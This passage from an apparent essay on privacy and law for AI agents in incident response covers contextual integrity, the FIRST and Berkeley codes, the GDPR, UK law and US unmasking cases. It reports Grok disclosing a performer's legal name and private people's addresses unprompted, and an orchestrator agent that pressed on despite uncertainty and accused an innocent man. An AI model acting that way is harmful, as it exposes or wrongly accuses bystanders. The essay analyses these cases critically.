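| Transmission principle | Anyone may read the code | The programmer doesn't know and can't reply |

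Even if the agent read only public pages, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle have all changed. The change in the type of information is the most serious, because the agent has inferred something that none of the pages contained. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the original data are enough to govern what someone infers from it. A norm that lets people read a programmer's code surely doesn't cover accusing the programmer of a crime.

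Nissenbaum rejects the idea that every collection of data violates privacy, and objects to treating security and privacy as a trade-off when the data flow needed for security is appropriate. Warning customers that someone has their passwords is an appropriate flow, even though it uses personal data.

A weakness of Nissenbaum's approach is that it requires someone to know the norms. Half of the German respondents were neutral about government OSINT, so there may be no settled norm for an AI agent that looks up strangers. Norms can also get worse. If every company did such lookups, people would come to expect them. Nissenbaum's answer is to consider the purpose of the social setting. Incident response exists to stop attacks and repair the damage, and a person's name rarely helps with either, as earlier sections explained.

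### When someone assembles the pieces

A person may accept that each fact about them is public and still object when a stranger gathers them all in one place. Practical obscurity is the protection people have because facts about them are scattered and tedious to collect. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989 when it let the FBI withhold a person's compiled criminal record, even though much of the information was public elsewhere.

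Critics are right that this protection was only a side effect of how much it cost to compile a profile, that it also shelters guilty people, and that it is disappearing now that an agent can do the work for a few dollars. But the falling cost makes the harm more likely, and an agent that compiles a profile creates a new record that others can copy.

In early 2026, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok disclosed an adult film performer's legal name on the social network X. She had worked under a stage name since 2012 and tried to keep her legal name private. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, Grok also gave her date of birth, and nobody had asked for either. CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* reports that Grok disclosed her address, so the accounts differ.

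The performer said her legal name became public only after Grok's answer, and other AI scrapers then spread her private information across the internet. Impersonation accounts and reposts of stolen content under her legal name reportedly followed. If Grok found the name in an obscure record, it had been technically available for years without doing her this harm.

In December 2025, Harrison Dupré, a writer for the technology site Futurism, reported that Grok would give out ordinary people's home addresses with very little prompting. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Sherman (2026) recounts that Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who weren't public figures. Sherman connects the problem to data brokers, which collect and sell personal records.

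In the Cline case, the harm came from naming the wrong person. Grok apparently got the performer's name right, and the accuracy made things worse for her. A defensive agent therefore needs a good reason to look for a name, however reliable its methods are. Grok also gave the name without being asked, which a defensive agent shouldn't do.

### Two codes with different purposes

The Berkeley Protocol and the ethics code of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) are the obvious places to look for rules. The protocol is for people investigating war crimes and human rights violations. FIRST is the incident responders' own association and had teams from 539 organizations when it launched the code, according to Dark Reading's *FIRST Announces Cyber Response Ethical Guidelines*.

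The code of FIRST (2019) gives specific guidance on necessity. Team members should adjust what they collect as the investigation's needs change, leave out of their reports any data that isn't directly relevant to the incident and its repair, and store sensitive data so that they can easily destroy it afterwards. The Berkeley Protocol puts more weight on preparation. Investigators assess the digital threats and risks and write an online investigation plan before they start, and the protocol includes a template for the plan. A defensive agent could similarly record what it is trying to find out before each search, which would make it harder for the agent to drift from studying an attack to studying a person.

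The protocol has stricter verification requirements because its users may have to convince a court. OHCHR warns that online material may be compromised or misattributed, and treats preservation, verification and analysis as separate steps. Prosecutors usually have to show that the material is authentic and account for who has handled it since it was collected. FIRST asks teams to work from verifiable facts and to share the evidence behind their claims or explain why they can't. It also asks them to label every hypothesis as one, which the Cline agent's first report did not do.

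Both documents ask investigators to limit the harm they do to others. The protocol's foreword mentions witnesses, victims and people who document abuses at their own risk. FIRST tells responders to share data with third parties only if the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. FIRST also lists a duty to respect human rights, which covers the personal information that teams see during an incident and bias "built into algorithms". That duty is broad, though, and includes no procedure for people a team wrongly suspects.

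The biggest difference is that the Berkeley Protocol exists to help bring perpetrators to justice, so investigators who use it often aim to name them. Incident responders can borrow its methods without adopting that aim. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that journalists need their own protocol despite the Berkeley Protocol's contribution. Incident responders have at least as good a case for their own, because they have to work while an attack is under way.

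### The username in the attack script

In the password attack, neither code gives the company's agent a reason to delay blocking the home IP address and resetting the affected passwords.

The email address in the script is worth checking against the attempted logins, which the company already has. If it is among them, its owner may well be another victim and should get the same warning as the others. The agent can make this check without opening any web pages about that person.

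The username is a harder case. The agent could search specialist security sources for other attacks with the same username, which fits the Darmstadt team's advice and could reveal more about this attack. Searching the open web for the owner's identity has no such defensive use, so the agent should report that the script contained a username whose owner is unknown. If the security team later involves the police, it can give them the script with that description.

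Even with this cautious approach, two of FIRST's duties conflict. The duty to inform favours sharing the username, because the same person may be attacking another company, but the duty to respect human rights favours leaving it out, because it may belong to an innocent programmer. The agent can usually avoid this conflict by sharing the script's fingerprint and a description of how the script works. If other teams really need the username, the agent should note in the warning that it may belong to a bystander.

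That label has to stay with the data when teams share it. FIRST wants teams to trust each other from the start and to extend that trust to teams their partners trust. This helps warnings spread quickly, but it would also help a false accusation spread. The same conflict between accuracy and trust came up in the Darmstadt interviews, where the quality of a vulnerability report was at stake rather than a person's reputation.

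Verification and data minimization can also conflict. To check whether a name is right, an agent has to read more about the person, perhaps including their job, home city and old accounts. The more carefully it checks, the more it learns about someone who may have done nothing wrong. The agent avoids this conflict if it doesn't look for a name.

The FIRST code sets no standard for how strong the evidence must be before a team names someone. Under the code, teams should seek permission before collecting data "under the control of a data owner", but it doesn't specify whether this applies to a public profile, or whether the owner would be the website or the person. It also doesn't require anyone to tell a person that a team investigated them and found nothing. European and British data protection law, which the next section covers, gives more guidance on these points.

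The code also assumes that a human makes the decisions. All its duties are recommendations that responders may set aside after weighing the consequences. When duties conflict, responders should consider who might be affected, preferably talk to a colleague, and choose the option that violates the code least. If outside pressure makes that impossible, they may go ahead "possibly under protest" and note the dilemma.

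This advice is sensible for an experienced analyst but gives an agent dangerous freedom. The orchestrator in the Cline investigation had similar permission to note its uncertainty and carry on, and it accused an innocent man. When these duties conflict, an agent should withhold the personal data, continue containment and ask a person to decide.

That person will usually work for the company, and nobody in the discussion will represent the owner of the username. Riebe and colleagues suggest a committee with outside stakeholders to review the algorithms in OSINT tools. Such a committee would be far too slow to rule on a single lookup, but it could help set the rules for when an agent may make one, and it could include people who have been falsely identified.

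## European and British data protection law applied to one lookup

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is binding, unlike the voluntary codes that incident responders write for themselves. It has applied since May 2018. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU and has since amended it. Both laws cover almost anything a company does with personal data on a computer, including reading it, searching with it and drawing conclusions from it, so they apply to an identity lookup from the first query.

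The main duties fall on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. In the password attack, the controller is the company. The agent has no legal standing of its own. A security vendor that runs it on the company's instructions is a processor, which has fewer duties. If the agent looks someone up without being asked, the company would still struggle to argue that the lookup was not its own. If the company has an office in the EU, the GDPR applies to that office's work wherever the attacker lives.

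### Whether the IP address is personal data

Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The leading case on IP addresses is *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A visitor to German government websites sued to stop them keeping his IP address after each visit. The sites kept logs to prevent attacks and help prosecute attackers. His address was dynamic, meaning it changed with each new connection, and only his internet provider could tell whose it was.

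The court held that such an address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor using information held by the provider. German law did not let the provider give the customer's name directly to the operator. But after a cyberattack the operator could apparently go to the authorities, who could get the name from the provider and prosecute, and the court considered this indirect route sufficient. The address would not have been personal data for the operator if the law had prohibited identification, or if identification had taken so much time, money and labour that the risk of it was insignificant.

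Under this ruling, the attacker's address is personal data for the company, assuming its country offers a similar route. The court didn't distinguish attackers' addresses from those of ordinary visitors, so the rest of the login records are personal data too.

It is less clear whether a shared address is personal data. When hundreds of households use one address, the provider usually needs the exact time and the port number to tell their connections apart. If the company never recorded the port, perhaps nobody can trace the connection, and the company could argue that the address isn't personal data. *Breyer* didn't deal with that situation. The agent can't know what the provider is able to trace, so it should treat every address as personal data.

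The username and the email address in the script are easier to classify as personal data. The GDPR's definition of personal data mentions online identifiers, and the providers that issued the username and the address may know who the users are.

### When the same data is personal for one company only

The second important ruling is the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It pseudonymized some of them, replacing the commenters' identities with codes, and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about sharing their comments with Deloitte.

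The court held that pseudonymized data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. If the codes prevent a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB's duty to inform the people who wrote the comments depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments, so it made no difference whether Deloitte could. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the regulation's definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's and that the findings apply equally to the GDPR. The court sent the dispute back to the lower court.

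If the company replaces the IP addresses in its logs with random codes before sending the logs to an outside consultant, the consultant may not hold personal data. The company still does, and it must still tell its customers who receives their data. If it shares the plain addresses with another company attacked from the same address, the recipient could use the route described in *Breyer*, so the address is probably personal data for the recipient as well. This is an inference from the two rulings, neither of which decided the question.

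An AI agent could change whether other kinds of data count as personal. According to Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation*, the SRB ruling repeats that courts should consider the cost and time of identification and the technology available. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost only a few dollars per profile. A collection of anonymous forum posts that was once too laborious to trace may therefore now be personal data for a company with such an agent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's data protection authorities, published draft anonymization guidelines in 2026 that support this reading. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* explains that the draft considers which means each organization is reasonably likely to use.

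How much difference the agent makes still has to be inferred. The experiments worked well mainly on people who had written a lot about themselves, and an agent that produces a wrong name hasn't identified anyone. A company's rule forbidding its agent to look people up would be weaker evidence than a block that the agent can't switch off, because *Breyer* refers to identification that the law prohibits, and a company can change an internal rule whenever it likes.

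The IP address was already personal data before the company had an agent, so none of this changes its status. A more capable agent brings more data under the GDPR, but the company gains no new permission to use that data.

### The proposal to change the definition

The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal data for an organization that couldn't reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else could. The EDPB and the EDPS objected. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes their view that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

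The member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. It keeps the GDPR's current definition of personal data and adds a provision on pseudonymization (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a Council working paper from June, gives the reasons for keeping the definition. Under a new one, whether data counts as personal would depend on each organization's capabilities and internal arrangements, which could weaken safeguards and make supervision much harder. The paper instead proposed a new Article 29a that would write the main points of the SRB ruling into the GDPR.

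The worry about capabilities is reasonable, and defensive agents make it more pressing because a company could gain or lose GDPR duties by changing its agent's settings. But keeping the definition doesn't remove the problem, because under the SRB ruling, whether data is personal already depends partly on who holds it.

None of this is law yet. Final negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament adopts its own position. The Parliament's talks have paused because of a split in its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. In November a coalition was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights, according to *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a statement from the French human rights league LDH. Even the Commission's version would probably have made little difference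 to the password attack, because the company itself has a legal route to the subscriber's identity. It would have mattered more for companies that receive coded logs.

### Why blocking may pass where naming fails

A company needs one of six lawful bases to use personal data. An attacker won't consent, so the company will usually rely on legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) list three conditions for this basis: the company must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh it. The guidelines are a draft about collecting training data, but the same test applies to a lookup.

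Recital 49 of the GDPR recognizes network and information security as a legitimate interest, but a recital explains the law and is not itself an operative rule. Recital 49 also covers only processing that is "strictly necessary and proportionate" for security. Its examples are preventing unauthorized access, stopping the spread of malicious code and stopping attacks that overload a service, and it does not mention identifying the attacker.

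*Breyer* supports using IP addresses for security, but it doesn't permit every security log. The EU Court of Justice rejected a strict reading of German law that would have stopped websites from keeping addresses after a visit to protect their services, because that reading left no room to balance the competing interests. The court didn't do the balancing itself, and in 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent the case back to a lower court for findings on how serious the threat of attack was.

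The table applies the test to four steps the agent might take.

| Step | Purpose | Necessity | Balance | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the IP address from the login page for an hour | Stopping the attack | Uses only data the company already has | Little harm to a bystander | Lawful. Courts accept the interest, and the rest is inference |
| Compare the script's email address with the attempted logins | Warning victims | Needs no new data | Helps the address's owner | Lawful, by inference |
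| Search specialist security sources for the username | Finding related attacks | May reveal other attack tools or servers | Small risk if the agent doesn't look for a name | Probably lawful, by inference |
| Search the open web for the username's owner | Holding someone to account | Adds nothing to the defence, and official routes give better evidence | Serious harm if the name is wrong | Probably unlawful, by inference |

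The last row needs more argument, because holding someone to account can be a legitimate interest. In *Rīgas satiksme* (2017), a taxi passenger in Latvia had opened a door into a passing trolleybus, and the transport company wanted the passenger's details from the police so that it could sue. The CJEU had no doubt that wanting to sue someone for damaging your property was a legitimate interest. In *Mircom* (2021), it accepted that a company could in principle record the IP addresses of people who shared its films and get their names from the internet provider, if national law allowed it and the requests were justified, proportionate and not abusive.

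A company that has lost money in a password attack can rely on both cases, but the companies in those cases sought names from someone who had a record of the person involved. A web search for a username doesn't show who was using the home connection, so it is a poor way to prepare a lawsuit. The company can preserve its logs and ask the police or a court to get the provider's records.

The best reply is that the police may never take the case, and a company shouldn't lose its only chance of finding the culprit. That makes the lookup more useful but not more reliable. If few attackers can be found, most of the names the agent gives would still be wrong, and the people named wouldn't know to object. Stronger evidence could change the balance. A résumé in the attacker's own files, as in the OALABS case, might justify a limited check by a person preparing a police report.

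A security purpose does not automatically justify processing personal data, even when nobody is trying to identify anyone. A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest* reports the board's warning that some security tools analyse the content of communications intrusively and on a large scale, which counts heavily when the security interest is weighed against people's rights. A short block is easy to justify partly because the agent needs little data for it.

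Browsing a stranger's profiles may also reveal their health, religion or political opinions. Article 9 prohibits the use of such data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests is not among the exceptions. One exception covers information that the person has "manifestly made public", but it wouldn't cover a friend's post about them.

### A private file about a suspected crime

Article 10 allows the use of data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorizes it and provides appropriate safeguards. A company that stores "this person attacked our customers" next to a name may therefore need a specific legal provision as well as a legitimate interest.

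In *GC and Others* (2019), the CJEU held that information about criminal proceedings counts as offence data even if those proceedings never established that the person committed the crime. The case did not settle whether a company's own suspicion counts before proceedings begin. The company should assume that Article 10 applies, because it would be odd to protect information about a formal charge but not an untested accusation by an AI agent.

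National laws differ on what victims may do with data about offences. French law lets a victim process it to prepare and pursue legal action, but only for as long as is strictly proportionate. Dutch law lets an organization use data about offences against itself or its staff to protect its own interests. A company with customers across Europe therefore can't assume that a file lawful in one country is lawful in another.

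The wording of a record may also matter. "Password attempts came from this address" describes network traffic, while "This subscriber committed an offence" accuses a person. Treating every entry of the first kind as a criminal record would make ordinary security work almost impossible. No ruling discussed here makes exactly this distinction, but the distinction gives the company a legal reason to record only infrastructure and accounts.

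### Telling the person

When a company gets personal data from somewhere other than the person it concerns, Article 14 requires it to tell that person who holds the data, what for and where it came from, among other things. The company must do this within a reasonable period and no later than a month after getting the data. If it plans to pass the data to another recipient, it must inform the person by the time it first does so.

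This gives people some of the protection that the FIRST code lacks. If the agent finds a programmer's profile and the company keeps it, the company should normally tell the programmer, even if it decides that he had nothing to do with the attack. If the search finds three people with the same username, the company may have to notify all three.

The company doesn't have to notify the person if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the processing. A delay can be justified because a suspect who learns of an investigation might delete evidence. That reason no longer applies once the company has cleared the person. To protect criminal investigations, national law may also restrict the duty to notify.

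Under the EDPB's draft on web scraping, companies collecting huge datasets may not have to inform everyone individually. A company would find it hard to argue the same for an identity lookup, because the agent was looking for one particular person and may well have found a way to contact them, and sending one email is hardly disproportionate. Applying the draft to an agent's search results in this way is an inference from the text. So is the view that deleting an unwanted profile immediately would usually remove any need for a notice.

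The login records, by contrast, come from the visitor's own connection, so the company can generally cover them in the privacy notice on its website.

### Automated decisions and advance assessments

Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing access to one login page for an hour probably isn't significant enough, but a report that sends police to someone's home probably is. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent.

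Putting a manager's name on the report doesn't necessarily stop an agent's identification of a suspect from counting as an automated decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a credit agency calculated a score and a bank decided whether to lend. The CJEU held that producing the score was an automated decision where the bank drew strongly on it. By analogy, if an agent names a suspect with "high confidence" and the manager always forwards its reports, the agent may in effect have made the decision. No court discussed here has applied *SCHUFA* to incident response. A reviewer should at least see the evidence and the alternative explanations, and have the authority to reject the name.

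The Omnibus negotiations haven't removed this restriction. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The company must also carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. In it, the company describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and plans how to reduce the risks. An agent that can search for strangers, combine information from several sites and link the result to a crime almost certainly needs one, though this too is an inference. If the risk is still high after the company has done what it can to reduce it, the company must consult the regulator before the processing starts.

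Companies have to do this when they choose the agent's tools, because there won't be time during a weekend attack. That is also the easiest time to decide that the agent doesn't need open web search. The June working paper would extend to processors the GDPR's rule that data protection must be built into a system's design. A vendor that runs defensive agents for its customers would then have its own duty to limit what those agents collect.

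### Keeping data and passing it on

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. A company may keep data that identifies people only as long as its purpose requires, so different parts of one case need different deletion dates. France's regulator generally recommends keeping security logs for between six months and a year. If the company rejects a name the agent found, it has no purpose for keeping that name and should delete it at once. It can keep records it needs for legal claims, under tighter access controls.

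Under Recital 50, the company has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes to the authorities and sending them the relevant data. It can therefore usually report the attack to the police and include the IP address, the times and the script. It doesn't need a suspect's name to do so, as Hugging Face's report to law enforcement showed.

The CJEU limited this interest in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Meta had argued that it collected data about its users partly to share information with law enforcement. The court held that preventing and prosecuting crime in general was unrelated to a private company's commercial activity and could not, in principle, be its own legitimate interest. Reporting an attack on your own login page is different, but the ruling counts strongly against an agent that collects profiles of suspicious people in case the police later want them.

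*Breyer* supports the same conclusion. The court found that the German institutions, although part of the state, were acting like private parties and not as criminal law authorities when they ran their websites. An online shop has an even weaker claim to be acting as a criminal law authority.

Requests from authorities outside the EU need more care. According to A&O Shearman's account of the draft guidelines, a company may have a legitimate interest in complying if it is subject to the foreign law and would face penalties for refusing. It must still weigh that interest against the person's interests before handing anything over.

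Other companies need less information than the police do. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which sets security duties for important organizations, encourages them to share information about threats. Its recitals give IP addresses, web addresses, domain names, email addresses and timestamps as examples of the personal data this sharing may require. The list isn't exhaustive, but it matches what defenders use to block attacks and leaves out suspects' names.

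Sending data outside the EU also requires a recognized safeguard, such as an EU decision that the destination protects data adequately or a set of standard contract terms. This requirement can apply to the agent itself if it sends logs to a model hosted outside the EU. Before an attack, the company needs to check that a safeguard is in place and what the model's provider may do with the logs.

### When the suspect is an employee

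If the attack script came from a staff account, the agent could find the account holder in the company's own records, though someone else may have used the account.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the CJEU and also covers Britain, has its own rules on monitoring at work. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), an employer read an engineer's private messages on a work messaging account and dismissed him. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy because Romanian courts had not properly checked whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring went. It also told national courts to consider how intrusive the monitoring was, what reasons the employer had, whether a milder method would have worked and what consequences it had for the employee.

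*López Ribalta v Spain* (2019) shows that secret monitoring is sometimes allowed. A supermarket with large unexplained losses hid cameras over its tills for ten days and dismissed several employees for theft. The court found no violation, mainly because the manager reasonably suspected serious misconduct and the filming was limited in place and time. It warned that a slight suspicion would not be enough.

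Applied to a defensive agent, these cases support a search of relevant access logs when there is concrete evidence against an account, especially if the company has told staff about security monitoring. They give much less support to reading all of an employee's messages, and neither case approved a search of someone's private social media. National employment law can add conditions. For example, if a German company has a works council, the council has a say over technical systems that can monitor staff.

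An employee can also use the GDPR's right of access to ask what data the company holds about them, which may be the only way to challenge an agent's accusation. A European Trade Union Institute study, listed in *Digitaler Omnibus* by the German news site netzpolitik, concludes that the Commission's package would weaken workers' data rights. In its June paper, the Council rejects one suggestion that would have made it easier for companies to refuse requests they consider abusive.

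### Britain's crime exception and its re-identification offence

British law follows the same structure, and *Breyer* remains part of its background because the ruling dates from before Britain left the EU. The SRB ruling doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account. The regulator's guidance on coded data is similar. Osborne Clarke's *IT and data* explains that the guidance may treat such data as effectively anonymous for a recipient with no realistic means of reversing the codes.

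The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes detecting, investigating and preventing crime and catching or prosecuting offenders. A company relying on this list doesn't have to balance its interest against the person's. The Act also adds network security to the operative text as an example of an ordinary legitimate interest, which still requires balancing.

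This weakens one of the objections to an identity lookup, because a British company no longer has to show that its interest in finding a criminal outweighs the suspect's privacy. But the lookup must still be necessary. If the agent's search can't show who was behind the connection, and the police can get the provider's records, the lookup should fail that test for the same reason as before. This is an inference, and a court might be less strict about what investigating crime requires. The rules on fairness, accuracy and minimization still apply.

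The British rule on criminal data is also clearer because the Data Protection Act 2018 expressly includes allegations. A file that names a suspected attacker therefore needs to meet one of the conditions in the Act's first schedule. One condition covers preventing or detecting unlawful acts where asking for consent would defeat the purpose. The company normally also needs a written policy on how it handles and deletes such data, but not when it relies on this condition to pass the data to the police. Another schedule removes the duty to inform a suspect to the extent that doing so would be likely to harm the investigation.

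The 2025 Act replaced the general restriction on automated decisions with looser rules. Companies may make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person and let them comment, contest the result and ask for human intervention. Decisions based on sensitive data face stricter limits. These safeguards help little if the person doesn't know that an agent has accused them, so the case for human approval before a police report is as strong in Britain as in the EU.

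Section 171 of the 2018 Act, which has no direct counterpart in the GDPR, makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller who de-identified it. Data is de-identified if someone has processed it so that it no longer identifies a specific person without additional information. It is also an offence to knowingly or recklessly use data that someone else has unlawfully re-identified. The penalty for either offence is a fine.

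Searching for the username in the attack script would probably not be an offence under this section, because the username's owner chose it and no controller had removed a name from it. The same goes for the IP address in the company's own logs. The offence is more relevant if another company shares a list of affected customers with codes in place of their names, and the agent works out who they are. An agent can't commit the offence, but the person who gave it the list and open web access might have been reckless, particularly now that experiments have shown agents linking such records without being asked.

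The accused has a defence under the Act if they can show that the re-identification was necessary to prevent or detect crime, that the law or a court required or authorized it, or that it was justified in the public interest. It is also a defence to have reasonably believed that the person concerned or the controller had consented, or would have consented knowing the circumstances. Journalists have a separate defence, as do researchers who test whether de-identification works. The researchers must reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest, not intend to cause harm, and report the re-identification to the regulator or the controller without undue delay, within 72 hours where feasible.

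The crime defence is the natural one for an incident responder to choose, but it covers only re-identification that was necessary. If the partner company could have warned its own customers, the agent did not need to learn their names. A company that pseudonymizes its own logs can authorize someone to reverse the codes. An employee or vendor who lets an agent do so without that authorization may need one of the defences.

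## United States law: court-ordered identification and private investigation

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR, so an American company can usually let its agent search the web for a username without establishing a lawful basis or notifying anyone. The internet provider's records are much better evidence, but the company must go to court to get them, which takes weeks or months. A defensive agent by itself can collect only the weaker evidence, which takes minutes.

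### Suing someone whose name nobody knows

If the company in the password attack wants to know whose home connection the attempts came from, it can sue the attacker as "John Doe", a placeholder that American courts accept for an unknown defendant. The obvious claim is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. A company can usually sue under it if the attack caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year, including the cost of investigating.

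The next step is to send the internet provider a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. Federal rules normally require the two sides to confer before either can demand evidence, which is impossible when the defendant is unidentified. The company therefore asks the judge for permission to send the subpoena early. Many American homes get their internet from cable companies, which generally may identify a customer in a civil case only if a court orders it and the customer is notified. The customer can then ask the judge to block the subpoena before the provider reveals their name.

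The Stored Communications Act (SCA) allows online services to give a private party a customer's name and account records, though most insist on a subpoena. It doesn't allow them to disclose the content of messages in response to a civil subpoena. The company could therefore learn who registered the email address in the attack script without being able to read that person's mail.

The provider may delete its logs while the company is preparing its case. The police can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, but a private company can only ask. An agent can help by drafting that request immediately.

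### What courts require before unmasking a speaker

Courts developed the best-known tests for identification orders to protect anonymous speakers, often critics of a company. The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, and if filing a lawsuit were enough to get a critic's name, a company might sue only to learn it.

In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a software company wanted Yahoo to identify people who had posted about it on a message board. The New Jersey appeals court set requirements for unmasking anonymous speakers, which EFF's *Dendrite Int'l, Inc. v. Doe No. 3* summarizes. The plaintiff must try to notify the anonymous person, for instance by posting on the same message board, and must specify the exact statements it is suing over. It must also have a valid legal claim and evidence for each part of that claim. The judge then balances the speaker's interest in anonymity against the strength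 of the case and the plaintiff's need for the name. Dendrite failed because it hadn't shown that the posts harmed it.

The same court, the New Jersey Appellate Division, reached the opposite result in *Immunomedics, Inc. v. Jean Doe*, where a company alleged that an anonymous poster was an employee who had revealed confidential information. The company explained that its complaint was vague partly because a detailed one would have made the secrets public. A hacking victim faces a similar problem because a detailed complaint can show other attackers how the break-in worked.

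In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a local politician in Delaware sued over anonymous comments on a blog. The state's supreme court kept the notice requirement and required the plaintiff to have enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, meaning enough for a jury to decide in the plaintiff's favour. It dropped *Dendrite*'s separate balancing step because it thought the evidence requirement already balanced the parties' interests. The politician lost because no reasonable reader would have taken the comments as statements of fact.

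Under Cahill, a plaintiff needs evidence only on matters within the plaintiff's control. Gleicher (2008), a Yale Law Journal survey of the competing standards, explains that this exception is necessary because some parts of a claim can depend on what the unknown person knew or intended. Intent is easier to show in a password attack, since several hundred attempts with stolen passwords show that somebody meant to break in, even if they don't show who.

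Notice is arguably the most valuable part of both tests, because without it the judge hears only from the company. In a brief for an anonymous speaker, the advocacy group Public Citizen accused the company seeking the speaker's name of deliberately failing to give notice.

### The subscriber who had not shared the film

A successful subpoena can still lead to the wrong defendant, as it did in *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018). The owner of the film *The Cobbler* found that someone had repeatedly shared it from an IP address in Portland, Oregon. According to Disruptive Competition Project's *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales Provides Additional Clarity on Contributory Infringement*, the owner sent 400 notices to the address and got no reply. The owner sued the unknown user and subpoenaed Comcast, which identified the subscriber.

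In *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018, Justia), a film's owner sued an internet subscriber for infringement, although it had found nothing that pointed to him in particular. He ran an adult foster care home, where residents and visitors could use the connection. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the claim. It held that being the subscriber "does not create a reasonable inference that he is also the infringer", because several people and devices may share one IP address.

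The film's owner had also argued that the subscriber should have policed his internet connection. The court said such a duty would put at risk anyone who shares access with a roommate or can't keep out "a frugal neighbor", as quoted in the ABA Journal. According to IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit finds no Copyright Infringement by Owner of Infringing IP Address* (2018), the film's owner had to pay nearly $18,000 of the subscriber's legal fees.

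Courts disagree about whether an IP address is enough to get a subpoena. TorrentFreak's *Courts Want "Something More" Than an IP-Address to Catch Pirates* reports that a Nevada judge relied on *Cobbler* to refuse one. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., allowed one in a similar case, *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe*, because the plaintiff was suing whoever had shared the films and had not yet accused the subscriber. That seems the better approach, because an address is a good reason to ask the provider who the subscriber is, but not to accuse that person.

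The inference would be even weaker in the password attack, because the attempts may have come through a residential proxy.

### How much protection a hacker gets

Trying stolen passwords on a login page isn't speech in any ordinary sense, so a judge has little reason to demand the full Dendrite showing. A later New Jersey case, *Warren Hospital v. Does* (2013), supports this. The hospital alleged that unknown people had broken into its computer system to send staff insulting messages. *Identifying Unnamed Online Speakers* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2013) reports that the court limited Dendrite. The dispute involved speech, but the alleged break-in was unlawful whatever the messages said.

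The test that federal courts use for anonymous file sharing is a closer fit. In *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), the federal appeals court in New York considered whether the plaintiff had a concrete claim, how specific its request was, whether it had another way to get the name, how much it needed the name, and how much privacy the user could expect. A company with good logs of a password attack should easily satisfy most of these factors. If its agent can search the web, the hardest part may be showing that it has no other way to get the name, though the company could answer that a search result isn't evidence of who used the connection.

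A hacking investigation can also involve speech. Suppose the company sends a second subpoena to the website where the username in the script appears. If the username belongs to a programmer who published code that the attacker copied, the company would be unmasking an author. American courts have treated published source code as speech, so that subpoena should face something like the Dendrite test, even though the subpoena for the home connection doesn't. So should a subpoena to identify a researcher who anonymously publishes a security flaw.

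An agent that finds the programmer's name by searching the web avoids all these tests.

| | *Dendrite* | *Cahill* | *Arista* | Agent's web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the person | Required | Required | Not a separate factor | None |
| Evidence of a valid claim | For each part of the claim | Enough to reach a jury, where the plaintiff can get it | A concrete claim | None |
| Balancing | Anonymity against the case and the need | No separate step | Need, alternatives and expected privacy | None |
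| Who decides | A judge | A judge | A judge | The company, or the agent |

Courts wrote these tests for orders that force someone to reveal a name. The First Amendment mainly restrains the government, so it doesn't stop a company from reading public pages. But a person wrongly identified through a web search suffers much the same harm as one wrongly identified through a subpoena, and has less chance to object. A company could voluntarily adopt the easiest parts of the tests by writing down its evidence before any search for a name and having someone outside the investigation review it.

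### Limits that apply without a court

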